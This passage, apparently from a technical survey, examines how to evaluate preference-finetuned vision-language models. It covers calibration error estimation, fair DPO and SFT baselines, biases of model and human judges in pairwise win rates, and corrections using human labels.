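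On this reading, a token is "right" if it matches the reference. If the reference begins "A young boy" and the model predicts "A small boy", that counts as an error, although both may describe the picture correctly. The ECE would then show whether the model's confidence fits the variety of ways people word captions. It would be a poor measure of how often the model describes something that isn't there.

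The results also lack confidence intervals. With 1,000 probe examples, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.10, but it could much more easily explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.10. The results are therefore better evidence that cooling avoids the harm done by plain DPO than that it improves on the starting model.

According to the test description, that starting model had gone through the modified SFT stage. Zhang and colleagues report no ECE for ordinary SFT, although a table in their paper marks the new method as the only one of seven with "stable calibration". The closest evidence is the fall in entropy during ordinary SFT, but lower entropy is harmful only if accuracy falls short of the model's confidence. High entropy can also mean that a model is underconfident.

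Temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference. Suppose plain DPO gives four tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, the top token's probability falls to 0.54, within the range reported for the new method. The main text includes no temperature-scaled baseline, so we can't tell from this test whether the new loss makes confidence more informative or just flattens the distribution.

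### Win rates are often missing

The introduction of the CVPR paper still claims higher win rates than SFT-only and plain DPO on visual questions, binary judgments and open-ended tasks, though the abstract no longer mentions them. The main text doesn't name a judge, a set of prompts or a rule for ties for such a comparison. Unless supplementary results supply these details, the claim can't be checked.

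CIDEr can't replace a win rate because it rewards closeness to short reference captions, while a judge might prefer a longer, more detailed caption. The new method's 5.7-point lead over plain DPO on COCO therefore doesn't measure how often people would prefer its captions.

Other work on preference training for VLMs also tends to emphasise different measures. Chen (2026), in *SPECS*, uses preference training as a preparatory stage and reports gains of 4.1% on MEGA-Bench and 12.2% on MathVista. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, score answers about medical images one at a time. The main results of these and some earlier VLM studies are:

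| Study | Training method | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Cooling-weighted DPO | Caption scores, accuracy, one ECE test |
| Chen | Preference training as a first stage | Benchmark scores |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine variants of DPO | Accuracy, completeness, contradictions, expert error ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | SFT on corrected answers, then DPO | Hallucination tests |
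| Zhou and colleagues | DPO on captions the model scored itself | Hallucination rates, benchmark scores |
| Xiao, Xu and Gan | Reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence | ECE, AUROC, accuracy |

These studies can't be combined into a single ranking of methods. A method may lower hallucination rates without changing the model's confidence, or lower ECE without producing captions that people prefer. The table is a small selection, but it shows how rarely studies report both calibration and pairwise preference for the same finetuned VLM.

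### Nine variants of DPO on medical images

The medical benchmark is fairer to SFT than many papers are, because the SFT model and the nine DPO models learn from the same underlying material. Kim and colleagues start from two medical VLMs with language models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each, they sample 10,000 instructions from the model's own training data and base both SFT and the preference pairs on them.

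Five of the variants change only the text. In the simplest, GPT-4o rewrites the correct answer with invented errors, and the rewritten answer becomes the loser. Two other variants keep the answer $y$ the same and change the image. If $m$ is the original image, $m'$ a version with added noise and $q$ the question, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid m', q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m', q)}\right]\right)$$

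This trains the model to give the correct answer more probability when the relevant evidence is visible. The last two variants combine both kinds of contrast.

The tests cover three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images, 164 captions for medical images of many kinds, and 1,031 chest X-ray reports. For captions and reports, an AI model splits the reference text into single clinical statements and checks each one against the VLM's output. Completeness is the share of statements that the output supports, and the contradiction rate is the share that it contradicts. All values are percentages:

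| | LLaVA-Med: base | SFT | Nine DPO variants | HuatuoGPT-Vision: base | SFT | Nine DPO variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question accuracy | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0–42.0 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6–53.2 |
| Caption completeness | 9.1 | 9.7 | 8.2–12.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.4–23.0 |
| Caption contradictions | 19.6 | 20.4 | 9.4–21.2 | 29.6 | 27.2 | 24.7–28.8 |
| Report completeness | 15.8 | 11.0 | 10.8–18.3 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 21.5–22.8 |
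| Report contradictions | 11.9 | 13.6 | 11.0–13.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 | 21.6–25.1 |

All nine DPO variants beat the base model on question accuracy, so without an SFT baseline they could all have looked successful. But DPO was more accurate than SFT in only 7 of the 18 combinations of variant and model. The only variant that beat SFT on both models was the simplest one, in which GPT-4o wrote the rejected responses, and its lead on LLaVA-Med was just 0.3 points.

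Preference training did better at avoiding contradictions in captions, where 14 of the 18 combinations had a lower contradiction rate than SFT. Some of the improvement may come from captions that describe less. The variant with the lowest contradiction rate on LLaVA-Med, 9.4%, also had the lowest completeness, 8.2%, which was below the base model's. Small differences are weak evidence because there were only 164 captions.

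A comparison also needs to include the base model, because a method can beat SFT and still leave the model worse than it was before finetuning. On X-ray reports, SFT lowered LLaVA-Med's completeness from 15.8% to 11.0%. Eight of the nine DPO variants scored higher than SFT, but only two of those eight also beat the base model.

Kim and colleagues also examined the errors by hand. In image captioning, the base LLaVA-Med misread the image in 90% of its outputs, severely in 82.5% and slightly in 7.5%. (The paper gives the base model's severe error rate as 90% in one place, which appears to be the total.) After training with one of the DPO methods, severe errors fell to 50% and slight ones rose to about 30%, so around 80% of the captions still contained a misreading. Accuracy on short questions doesn't capture this shift, and a win rate would do so only if the judge could recognise a severe medical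 error.

They then sorted the misreadings into four types and built preference pairs to target them, by changing key words in the text and finding similar images that made the answer wrong. On LLaVA-Med, this raised question accuracy by 6.9 points over the base model, 4.6 over SFT and 3.6 over the best of the nine earlier variants. That variant had beaten SFT by only 1 point, so well-chosen pairs seem to matter more here than the differences between existing methods. But the comparison uses the SFT model from the original benchmark, so it doesn't show how much SFT would gain from new examples aimed at the same four types of error.

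### How much preference training adds after SFT

Win rates for successive training stages are easier to find in work on text. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts in these fields built an Arabic and English dataset of roughly 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs.

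The experts compared answers from three language models, including the one they intended to train. They kept a prompt only if they judged at least one answer unacceptable, and then wrote a better answer or edited an existing one to improve it. The improved answers became SFT examples, and the unacceptable ones later served as the rejected answers in preference pairs. At least some of the rejected answers were therefore the trained model's own mistakes.

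For evaluation, experts compared answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | First preferred | Neither | Second preferred | Win rate of the first, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model against baseline | 51.3% | 34.3% | 14.4% | 68.5% |
| SFT and preference training against SFT only | 28.0% | 51.1% | 20.9% | 53.6% |

The baseline is a model trained without the experts' data. SFT on that data made a large difference that chance can't plausibly explain ($p < 0.001$). The preference stage had a smaller lead, 28.0% to 20.9%, that may well be due to chance ($p = 0.166$). Under a normal approximation, that p-value corresponds to a 95% interval from about −3 to +17 points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

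The difference is partly due to the choice of opponent, since the preference-trained model was compared with a model that had already learned from the experts' answers. The preference pairs also drew on curated answers, so they mainly added bad answers for contrast. If a paper compared only the final model with the baseline, it would attribute gains from SFT to preference training. Comparing the two trained models directly avoids this problem, but the main text of the cooling-weighted DPO paper does not include that comparison.

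### What a fair comparison requires

A new method and its baselines should train on the same data. Zhang and colleagues use 75% of their data for the first stage and 25% for preference training. The SFT-only baseline should therefore also train on the winning captions in the remaining 25%, or it will have seen fewer good captions than the new method. Zhang and colleagues don't say in the main text how they divided the data for their baselines. Losing captions are harder to match because SFT can't use them directly. When GPT-4o writes the losing captions, they carry information from a stronger model, so a strict test would use the same GPT-4o budget for extra good captions for the SFT baseline.

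An SFT baseline trained on the same number of examples as DPO gets less than half the compute, so it is worth giving it more passes over the data and keeping the best version. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass that computes a training update takes twice as much compute as the forward pass that computes probabilities. If a forward pass on one answer is 1 unit, an SFT step on one answer takes 3 units. A DPO step takes 8 units, with 6 for training on the winning and losing answers and 2 for running both through the frozen reference model.

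Zhang and colleagues report that their method halves the number of steps to convergence. But each step of the first stage processes a bad caption as well as a good one, so it can take about twice as much compute as an ordinary SFT step. If it does, halving the number of steps saves no compute. The cooling weight adds almost no compute, because DPO already calculates the log-probability it needs.

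Baselines also need tuning. Plain DPO depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training, and a baseline trained past its best point will look too weak. Cooling-weighted DPO adds four more settings: $C$, $\lambda$, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$. If its developers try many combinations but leave plain DPO untuned, the extra search alone can produce a gain. For example, if the scores of equally good settings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 16 will be, on average, about 0.9 points above a single try. Every method should get a similar number of trials, and developers should choose the settings on questions outside the test set.

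If a method has two new parts, each needs its own control. For cooling-weighted DPO, this means training models with ordinary and modified SFT, each followed by no second stage, plain DPO or cooling-weighted DPO, all on the same data. The grid of COCO scores above approximates this experiment, but its values conflict, which is why the runs should be planned together. Papers should report each model's ECE and win rate alongside its accuracy. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the same stage improves both captions and calibration.

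For calibration, a paper should report each model's AUROC, and its ECE before and after temperature scaling. For win rates, it should compare the new model directly with the tuned SFT and DPO models, using the same prompts and answer-length limit. Each model also needs a suitable sampling temperature. At the same temperature, a model with a flatter output distribution writes more varied text than a model with a more peaked one, so a shared temperature could favour one of them for reasons that have little to do with what it learned.

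## How far can the judges be trusted?

A win rate depends on the judge's verdicts, and every judge makes mistakes. Two error rates determine how much they matter. Leaving ties aside, let $p$ be the share of prompts on which the new model's answer really is better. The judge credits the new model with a share $s$ of these true wins, and also with a share $f$ of its true losses. The observed win rate is then

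$$w = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

If the judge is right 80% of the time whichever answer is better, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.2. An observed win rate of 55% then implies a true one of about 58%. Such errors move every win rate towards 50%, so they shrink a difference but don't reverse it.

Errors that favor one model are more harmful. Suppose the judge picks the new model in 90% of the comparisons it should win and 25% of those it should lose, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers. If the two models are equally good, the new one will still show a win rate of 57.5%. Adding more prompts only makes this false lead look more certain.

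*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with 58 human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn text questions. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two experts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to images. Across 14 datasets, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 77% of non-tied pairs.

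These averages overstate how reliable the judges are for most finetuning papers. In the text-only study, GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. An SFT model and the DPO model trained from it are often closely matched. If the judge picked the better response 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it, an observed win rate of 55% would imply a true win rate of 62.5%.

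### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. An evaluator can detect it by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same text question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, for 24%. The test was hard because the two answers in each pair were so similar.

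Newer models still have the problem. Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran the swap test on five judges in *MM-JudgeBias*, using 200 image prompts with two good answers each. The judges differed widely in how often they kept their preference when the order of the answers changed.

Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer on 65% of prompts but whichever answer comes first on the other 35%. If A always comes first, its win rate is 0.65 × 60% + 35%, or 74%. If A always comes second, its win rate is 39%.

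The remedy is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate in the example becomes 56.5%. Randomising the order gives the same result on average and needs only one verdict per prompt. Either way, the bias no longer favours one model, but A's win rate still falls between 50% and the true 60%, because the judge's verdicts on a third of the prompts don't depend on quality.

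A judge's verdict can also change because of random variation, not position. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V the same image comparisons six times, only 67.5% of the pairs got the same verdict in more than half of the runs. An evaluator needs to repeat the comparison in each order to tell position bias from random variation.

Zheng and colleagues also added three worked examples to the judge's prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%. They did not make this their default because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

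### Verbosity

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 text answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list and put the rephrased version in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

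Later tests with images also found this bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, lengthening answers without changing their meaning raised the average score from GPT-4V by 0.6 points and from Gemini by 0.75, on a 1-to-5 scale. Lee and colleagues added filler sentences by hand to 200 answers and showed each pair in both orders, which separates the effect of length from that of position. Verbosity swayed their judges even more than position did, and some strongly favoured the padded answers.

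The usual remedy is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues developed for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 text-only questions. It uses a regression to estimate how much of the judge's preference goes with length. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{new model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,g(d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $g$ is a function that levels off for very large differences, and $g(0)=0$. The program estimates $a$ and $b$ from the verdicts and then computes the win rate as if $d$ were always zero. If $a$ is 0.05 and the length term typically adds 0.32, the ordinary win rate is about 59% and the length-controlled one is about 51%.

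Those invented numbers are close to a real result for DPO. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) trained Llama2-7B, a text-only model, with several preference losses and compared each version with the SFT model it started from. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to AlpacaEval's questions:

| Training method | Win rate over SFT | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 54.10% | 39.38% |
| R-DPO | 52.50% | 41.49% |
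| IPO | 58.59% | 49.60% |
| SimPO | 58.48% | 49.73% |
| DPO | 59.16% | 51.26% |
| KTO | 58.50% | 51.94% |
| Soft Preference Optimization | 61.63% | 56.25% |

Length control reduces DPO's advantage from 9.2 points to 1.3. Every method in the table beats SFT on the ordinary win rate, but four of the seven fall below 50% once the regression accounts for length. R-DPO is one of the four, although its loss includes a penalty for long answers.

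Even DPO's remaining 1.3 points may not be real. Each win rate is the highest from a few epochs, chosen using the same judge and questions that produced the final figures. Picking the best epoch inflates the result, just as trying many settings does. The average inflation is about 0.85 points for three equally good epochs whose results vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The SFT opponent gets no such advantage. The 1.3 points are also smaller than the standard error of an ordinary win rate near 50%, which is about 1.8 points with 805 questions.

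Length control can remove too much of a caption's advantage or too little. A longer caption may win because it mentions more of what is in the image, but the regression discounts this detail along with padding. Length control also doesn't correct for other features of style, so a model that learns to write in confident bullet points could still gain wins without getting better at interpreting images.

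### The judge's own and related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to the same text models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But the judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues considered the result inconclusive.

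In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) designed a larger test to separate preference from quality. They had 12 VLMs each write one caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to captions by writer $i$. The method standardises these averages twice:

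$$u_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i}{\text{sd}_i}, \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - \text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j}$$

The first step compares each judge's scores across the 12 writers, which removes differences in how strict the judges are. The second compares the 12 judges on the same writer, which removes differences in how good the writers are. For $i = j$, the remainder shows how much higher a model rates its own captions than the other judges do.

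All 12 models had a positive self-preference score, both with and without reference captions. If there were no such bias and each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and GPT-4o scored 0.55. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks.

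These scores are in standard deviations of the 12 judges' ratings, so even a small preference gives a high score if the other judges agree closely. They therefore do not show how many points a win rate would move. With 12 judges the score cannot exceed about 3.3, which means that InternVL's own opinion accounts for most of the disagreement about its captions. The second step also cancels any bias that all the judges share, so the test would not detect it if they all overrated fluent captions.

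Judges can also favour related models. Koyama and colleagues looked at four models built on Qwen language models, including Molmo-7B-D, which has a different name and developer. Nine of the 12 ratings these models gave one another were higher than average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which both reused parts of its training data, and one of which also reused its connection module.

Using a judge from another family is therefore sensible but not always enough. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 come from different companies and still showed a strong mutual preference, for reasons that Koyama and colleagues could not determine. If both finetuned models come from the same base, as with the SFT and DPO versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family preference may partly cancel out, but not if training brings one of them closer to the judge's preferences.

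In *Soft Preference Optimization*, GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. The preference-trained models were therefore trained on labels from a model closely related to the judge, while the SFT opponent was not. This difference may explain part of DPO's lead, and controlling for length would not necessarily remove its effect.

Koyama and colleagues try to reduce self-preference by combining several judges, with weights fitted to about 26,000 human ratings of captions. An ensemble of five had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1) but lower on another (59.0 against 61.5). A three-judge version agreed better with human ratings on the second dataset (62.7) but had a higher self-preference score than the five-judge ensemble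 (0.45). Combining judges also costs more per verdict, and the evidence covers only one-sentence captions.

### Language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied language bias in pairwise judging. They gave seven judges text-only questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from a multiple-choice test that professionals had translated into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gaps between languages were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics.

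In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other in another language. Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was right minus its accuracy when the other answer was right. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 75% would have a preference of 10 percentage points. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

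One explanation for the preference for English is that judges favor text they find predictable, and most language models were trained on more English than any other language. Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring how probable each answer was under the judge. This probability correlated modestly with the judge's preference, at about 0.3 to 0.4 in absolute value, and judges still preferred English when the answers were equally predictable.

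An evaluator can avoid comparing answers across languages by requiring both models to answer in the language of the question and reporting a separate win rate for each language. This doesn't make the judge more accurate in Swahili. If the judge's choices are close to random in a language, the win rate stays near 50% whichever model is better, and including prompts in that language in an overall average hides real differences between the models. The experiments did not involve images, so the size of the effect for VLMs is unknown.

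### Judges that don't use the image

A judge of image descriptions also has to check them against the image, and many don't do so reliably. Lee and colleagues built *MM-JudgeBias* to measure this, with 1,804 test cases based on images from 29 existing benchmarks. Each case has a question and a response from one of three VLMs. A judge scores the response from 1 to 10, then scores it again after a change that ought to affect the score, such as replacing the image with a black rectangle.

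For changes of this kind, the measure is how far the score falls, as a share of how far it could fall:

$$\text{BD} = \text{average of } \frac{\max(0,\; y - \hat y)}{y - 1}$$

Here $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ is the score after the change. BD (bias deviation) is 1 if the judge always drops to the lowest score and 0 if it never lowers its score. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows the results for six judges and the average over all tests:

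| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question | No image or question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
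| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

A BD of 0.19 means that GPT-5.1 would lower a response's score from 9 to only about 7.5 when the image was blacked out. Nearly all the judges detected a question that didn't fit the response, but many missed an image that didn't fit. In one case, the response compared figures from a scanned financial report, and Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but treated this as irrelevant to the task and went on to check the response's reasoning.

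Larger models and models trained specifically for judging did not always judge better. LLaVA-Critic, a model finetuned to evaluate other models, scored slightly lower overall with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Reasoning before the verdict usually helped, but it did not help Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini's strong results may be partly due to the benchmark's design, since an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions and helped select them. All of these judges have newer successors that may behave differently.

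The benchmark also tests the opposite failure, where a judge changes its score after a harmless edit. When Lee and colleagues altered an image's colours, sharpness or orientation, scores shifted by an average of the equivalent of about 1.2 points for a response that had scored 8. Some of that shift may be justified, because mirroring a photograph changes the right answer to a question about left and right, and turning it upside down makes text harder to read.

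Pairwise judging might make judges look at the image more carefully, because contradictory answers ("four planes" and "six planes") show them where to look. The main experiments in *MM-JudgeBias* don't test this, because they score one response at a time. But a pairwise judge can seem reliable without seeing the image. In the older *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of non-tied pairs when it compared answers from text alone, and on 87.8% when it was given a detailed description of the image.

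The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4V judged only 355 of the 425 pairs when it had no visual information, and it may have skipped the pairs where that information mattered most. Still, the comparison shows that high agreement with people doesn't prove a judge uses the image. Many pairs differ enough in writing quality that people and the judge can reach the same verdict from the text. An evaluator can test the judge directly by replacing some of the images and checking whether its verdicts change.

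Lee and colleagues tried two prompts to make three judges more reliable. Under the first, the judge had to verify the question, the image and the response. Under the second, it also had to write down criteria, inspect each part and then combine its findings. The second prompt raised the average reliability of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.660 to 0.726 and that of GPT-5 mini from 0.612 to 0.645, while that of LLaVA-Critic-7B barely changed. The judges became better at detecting missing or mismatched material but also reacted more to harmless edits.

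Some judges do better if they can decline to give a score. With that option, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B declined in about half of the cases where the image, the question or both were missing. The scores they did give were no more reliable than before.

Another option is to have the judge answer the question before it sees the candidates. Zheng and colleagues tried this with ten text-only mathematics problems, presenting the candidates in both orders. Without this step, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, often on problems it could solve on its own. Asking it to work out a solution first, with the candidates in view, reduced this to 6. Showing it a solution it had written without seeing the candidates reduced it to 3. The same approach could work for counting planes, but a judge that miscounts will then reject the right answer with more confidence.

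### Human judges

Researchers usually check judges against human verdicts, but people disagree too. The experts in the MT-Bench study agreed with each other on 81% of non-tied pairs and 63% of all pairs, where random guessing would give 50% and 33%. If every non-tied pair had one right verdict and people made independent mistakes, 81% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 89% of the time. Some disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than error, since one reader may want a short answer and another a full one. People who share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can also agree often and still be wrong.

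Agreement also rises when people see the model's verdict first. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4V matched independent human verdicts on 68% of pairs across ten datasets, counting ties. When annotators saw its verdicts and said whether they agreed, they accepted 79%. When Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4 judgements that differed from their own, the experts called them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The model may have pointed out something they had missed, or its explanation may have swayed them. Annotators whose verdicts are used to test a judge should therefore give them before seeing the judge's.

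Human judges also have a position bias, which is why the Vision Arena corrects for votes in favour of the left-hand answer. Haste could be an even greater problem with images. Checking a long caption means going back to the photograph for every claim, and a wrong count of small objects is easy to miss. Suppose two VLMs are equally good, but on 30% of prompts a hurried annotator picks the more detailed caption without checking the image. If one model always writes more detail, it wins 0.7 × 50% + 30% = 65% of the comparisons.

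To reduce such errors, an evaluator can let annotators enlarge the image, ask them to mark false claims before choosing a winner, and pay them by the hour rather than by the verdict. The evaluator can also include some pairs with a known error to measure how often annotators miss it. Medical images and technical diagrams need annotators with the relevant training. Having several people judge each pair averages out individual lapses, but it doesn't remove a shared bias or settle a difference in taste.

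The choice of annotators matters too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, six of the paper's authors provided the human verdicts. They were told to ignore length and position, and their expertise probably made them more careful than typical users, but they may also have different preferences.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If the two error rates are known, the equation at the start of this section can be solved for the true win rate:

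$$p = \frac{w - f}{s - f}$$

With $w$ = 0.575, $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.25, this gives 50%, so the new model's apparent lead disappears. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together, because the judge's verdicts then depend little on which answer is better.

The error rates have to come from the comparison in question. A judge that is 85% accurate on a public benchmark may be much less accurate on two versions of the same VLM, and its errors may favour one of them. The evaluator should therefore draw a random sample of the test prompts and have people compare the same two models' answers. A simpler estimate then adds the average human correction to the judge's result:

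$$\text{corrected win rate} = \text{judge, all prompts} + (\text{humans, sample} - \text{judge, sample})$$

Suppose the judge gives the new model a 57.5% win rate on 1,000 prompts. On a random sample of 200 of these, the judge gives it 58% and people give it 51%. The corrected win rate is 57.5 + 51 − 58, or 50.5%. This estimate, a simple case of prediction-powered inference, allows for a biased judge but requires a random sample. If people review only difficult or surprising verdicts, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

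Human labels also determine much of the remaining uncertainty. With the lopsided judge described earlier and two equally good models, approximate 95% intervals would be:

| Evidence | Margin of error | Corrects the judge's bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on 1,000 prompts | ±3 points | No |
| People on 200 prompts | ±7 points | No judge involved |
| Judge on 1,000, corrected with people on 200 of them | ±6 points | Yes |

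Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts to the 200 human labels narrows the margin of error by only about a point. If the judge were right 95% of the time in both directions, the corrected margin would be about ±4 points. A paper that reports only the judge's interval of ±3 points therefore overstates its precision. It should report the corrected win rate with its wider interval, the number of human labels, and how often the judge and people disagreed in each direction.

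Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use existing public votes from Chatbot Arena instead of a new human sample. Five text-only reward models, which score single answers, generally gave higher scores to models with higher Arena ratings, but some models scored much higher than their ratings justified. The overrated models had all gone through preference optimisation. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, which come from a model judge. If this also holds for VLMs, a judge comparing preference optimisation with SFT may be biased towards preference optimisation.

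Zhu and colleagues correct the reward model by comparing a model it overrates with a reference model. They add a constant to the overrated model's scores so that the win rate implied by the reward model matches the one implied by the two models' Arena ratings. They then finetune the reward model on the corrected preferences. Scores on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose by a modest 0.74 points on average, although one reward model gained 5.2 points on the chat questions. The reward model with the least initial bias got slightly worse.

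The constant corrects the balance between the two models but doesn't show which individual answers the reward model misjudged. It also depends on ratings from thousands of public votes. A newly finetuned VLM has no such rating, so its developers would need to collect human comparisons.

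## How much do the two numbers change with the way they are computed?

Even with a reliable judge and a fixed set of answers, two evaluators can report different results. One may use ten bins for the expected calibration error (ECE) while the other uses two, or drop the ties that the other counts as half a win. Some of these choices can reverse a comparison between two finetuned models.

### Bins

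The ECE of 0.18 in the earlier three-group example depends on keeping answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 apart. If the two lower groups share a bin, its average confidence is 0.67 and its accuracy is 0.72. The overconfidence at 0.75 cancels part of the underconfidence at 0.55, and the ECE falls to 0.15. With all three groups in one bin, it falls to 0.10. Ordinary binning rules can produce each of these values from the same 100 answers:

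| Bins | Groups that share a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of equal width | None | 0.18 |
| Four of equal width, with 0.75 in the lower bin | 0.55 and 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Four of equal width, with 0.75 in the upper bin | 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Two of equal width | All three | 0.10 |
| Two of equal size | 0.55 and 0.75 | 0.15 |

Equal-width bins split the range of confidence into equal intervals, while equal-size bins each hold the same number of answers. With four equal-width bins, the result depends on which bin includes the values exactly on a boundary. This matters most for stated confidence, because a model may write the same round number for hundreds of answers.

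Merging bins never raises the ECE of a given set of answers, so it might seem safest to use many narrow bins. But a narrow bin holds few answers, and its accuracy then depends partly on luck. Suppose a VLM is perfectly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, and an evaluator sorts 200 of its answers into ten bins of 20. In a typical bin, accuracy will differ from confidence by about 0.07 through chance alone. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, which can't cancel between bins, so it comes out near 0.07 although the true value is zero. For a perfectly calibrated model with $n$ answers spread evenly over $M$ bins, and an accuracy near $a$ in each, the expected result is roughly

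$$\text{ECE from chance alone} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}$$

With ten bins, this bias is about 0.02 for 2,000 answers and 0.007 for 20,000. If the number of bins grows as fast as the number of answers, the bias never goes away. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) makes this point for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) propose increasing the number of bins with the cube root of the number of answers, so the number of bins doubles when there are eight times as many answers.

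The bias is largest for well-calibrated models, so their ECE looks closer to that of poorly calibrated ones. If a second model has the same accuracy but its confidence is 0.10 too high in every bin, its ECE on 200 answers averages about 0.11. The measured difference between the two models is then only about 0.04 on average, although the true difference is 0.10.

### Better estimators of ECE

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in realistic conditions. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Every binned estimator they tried had less bias with equal-size bins than with equal-width bins. Many classifiers give most of their answers a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers into the top bin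 and leave the others nearly empty.

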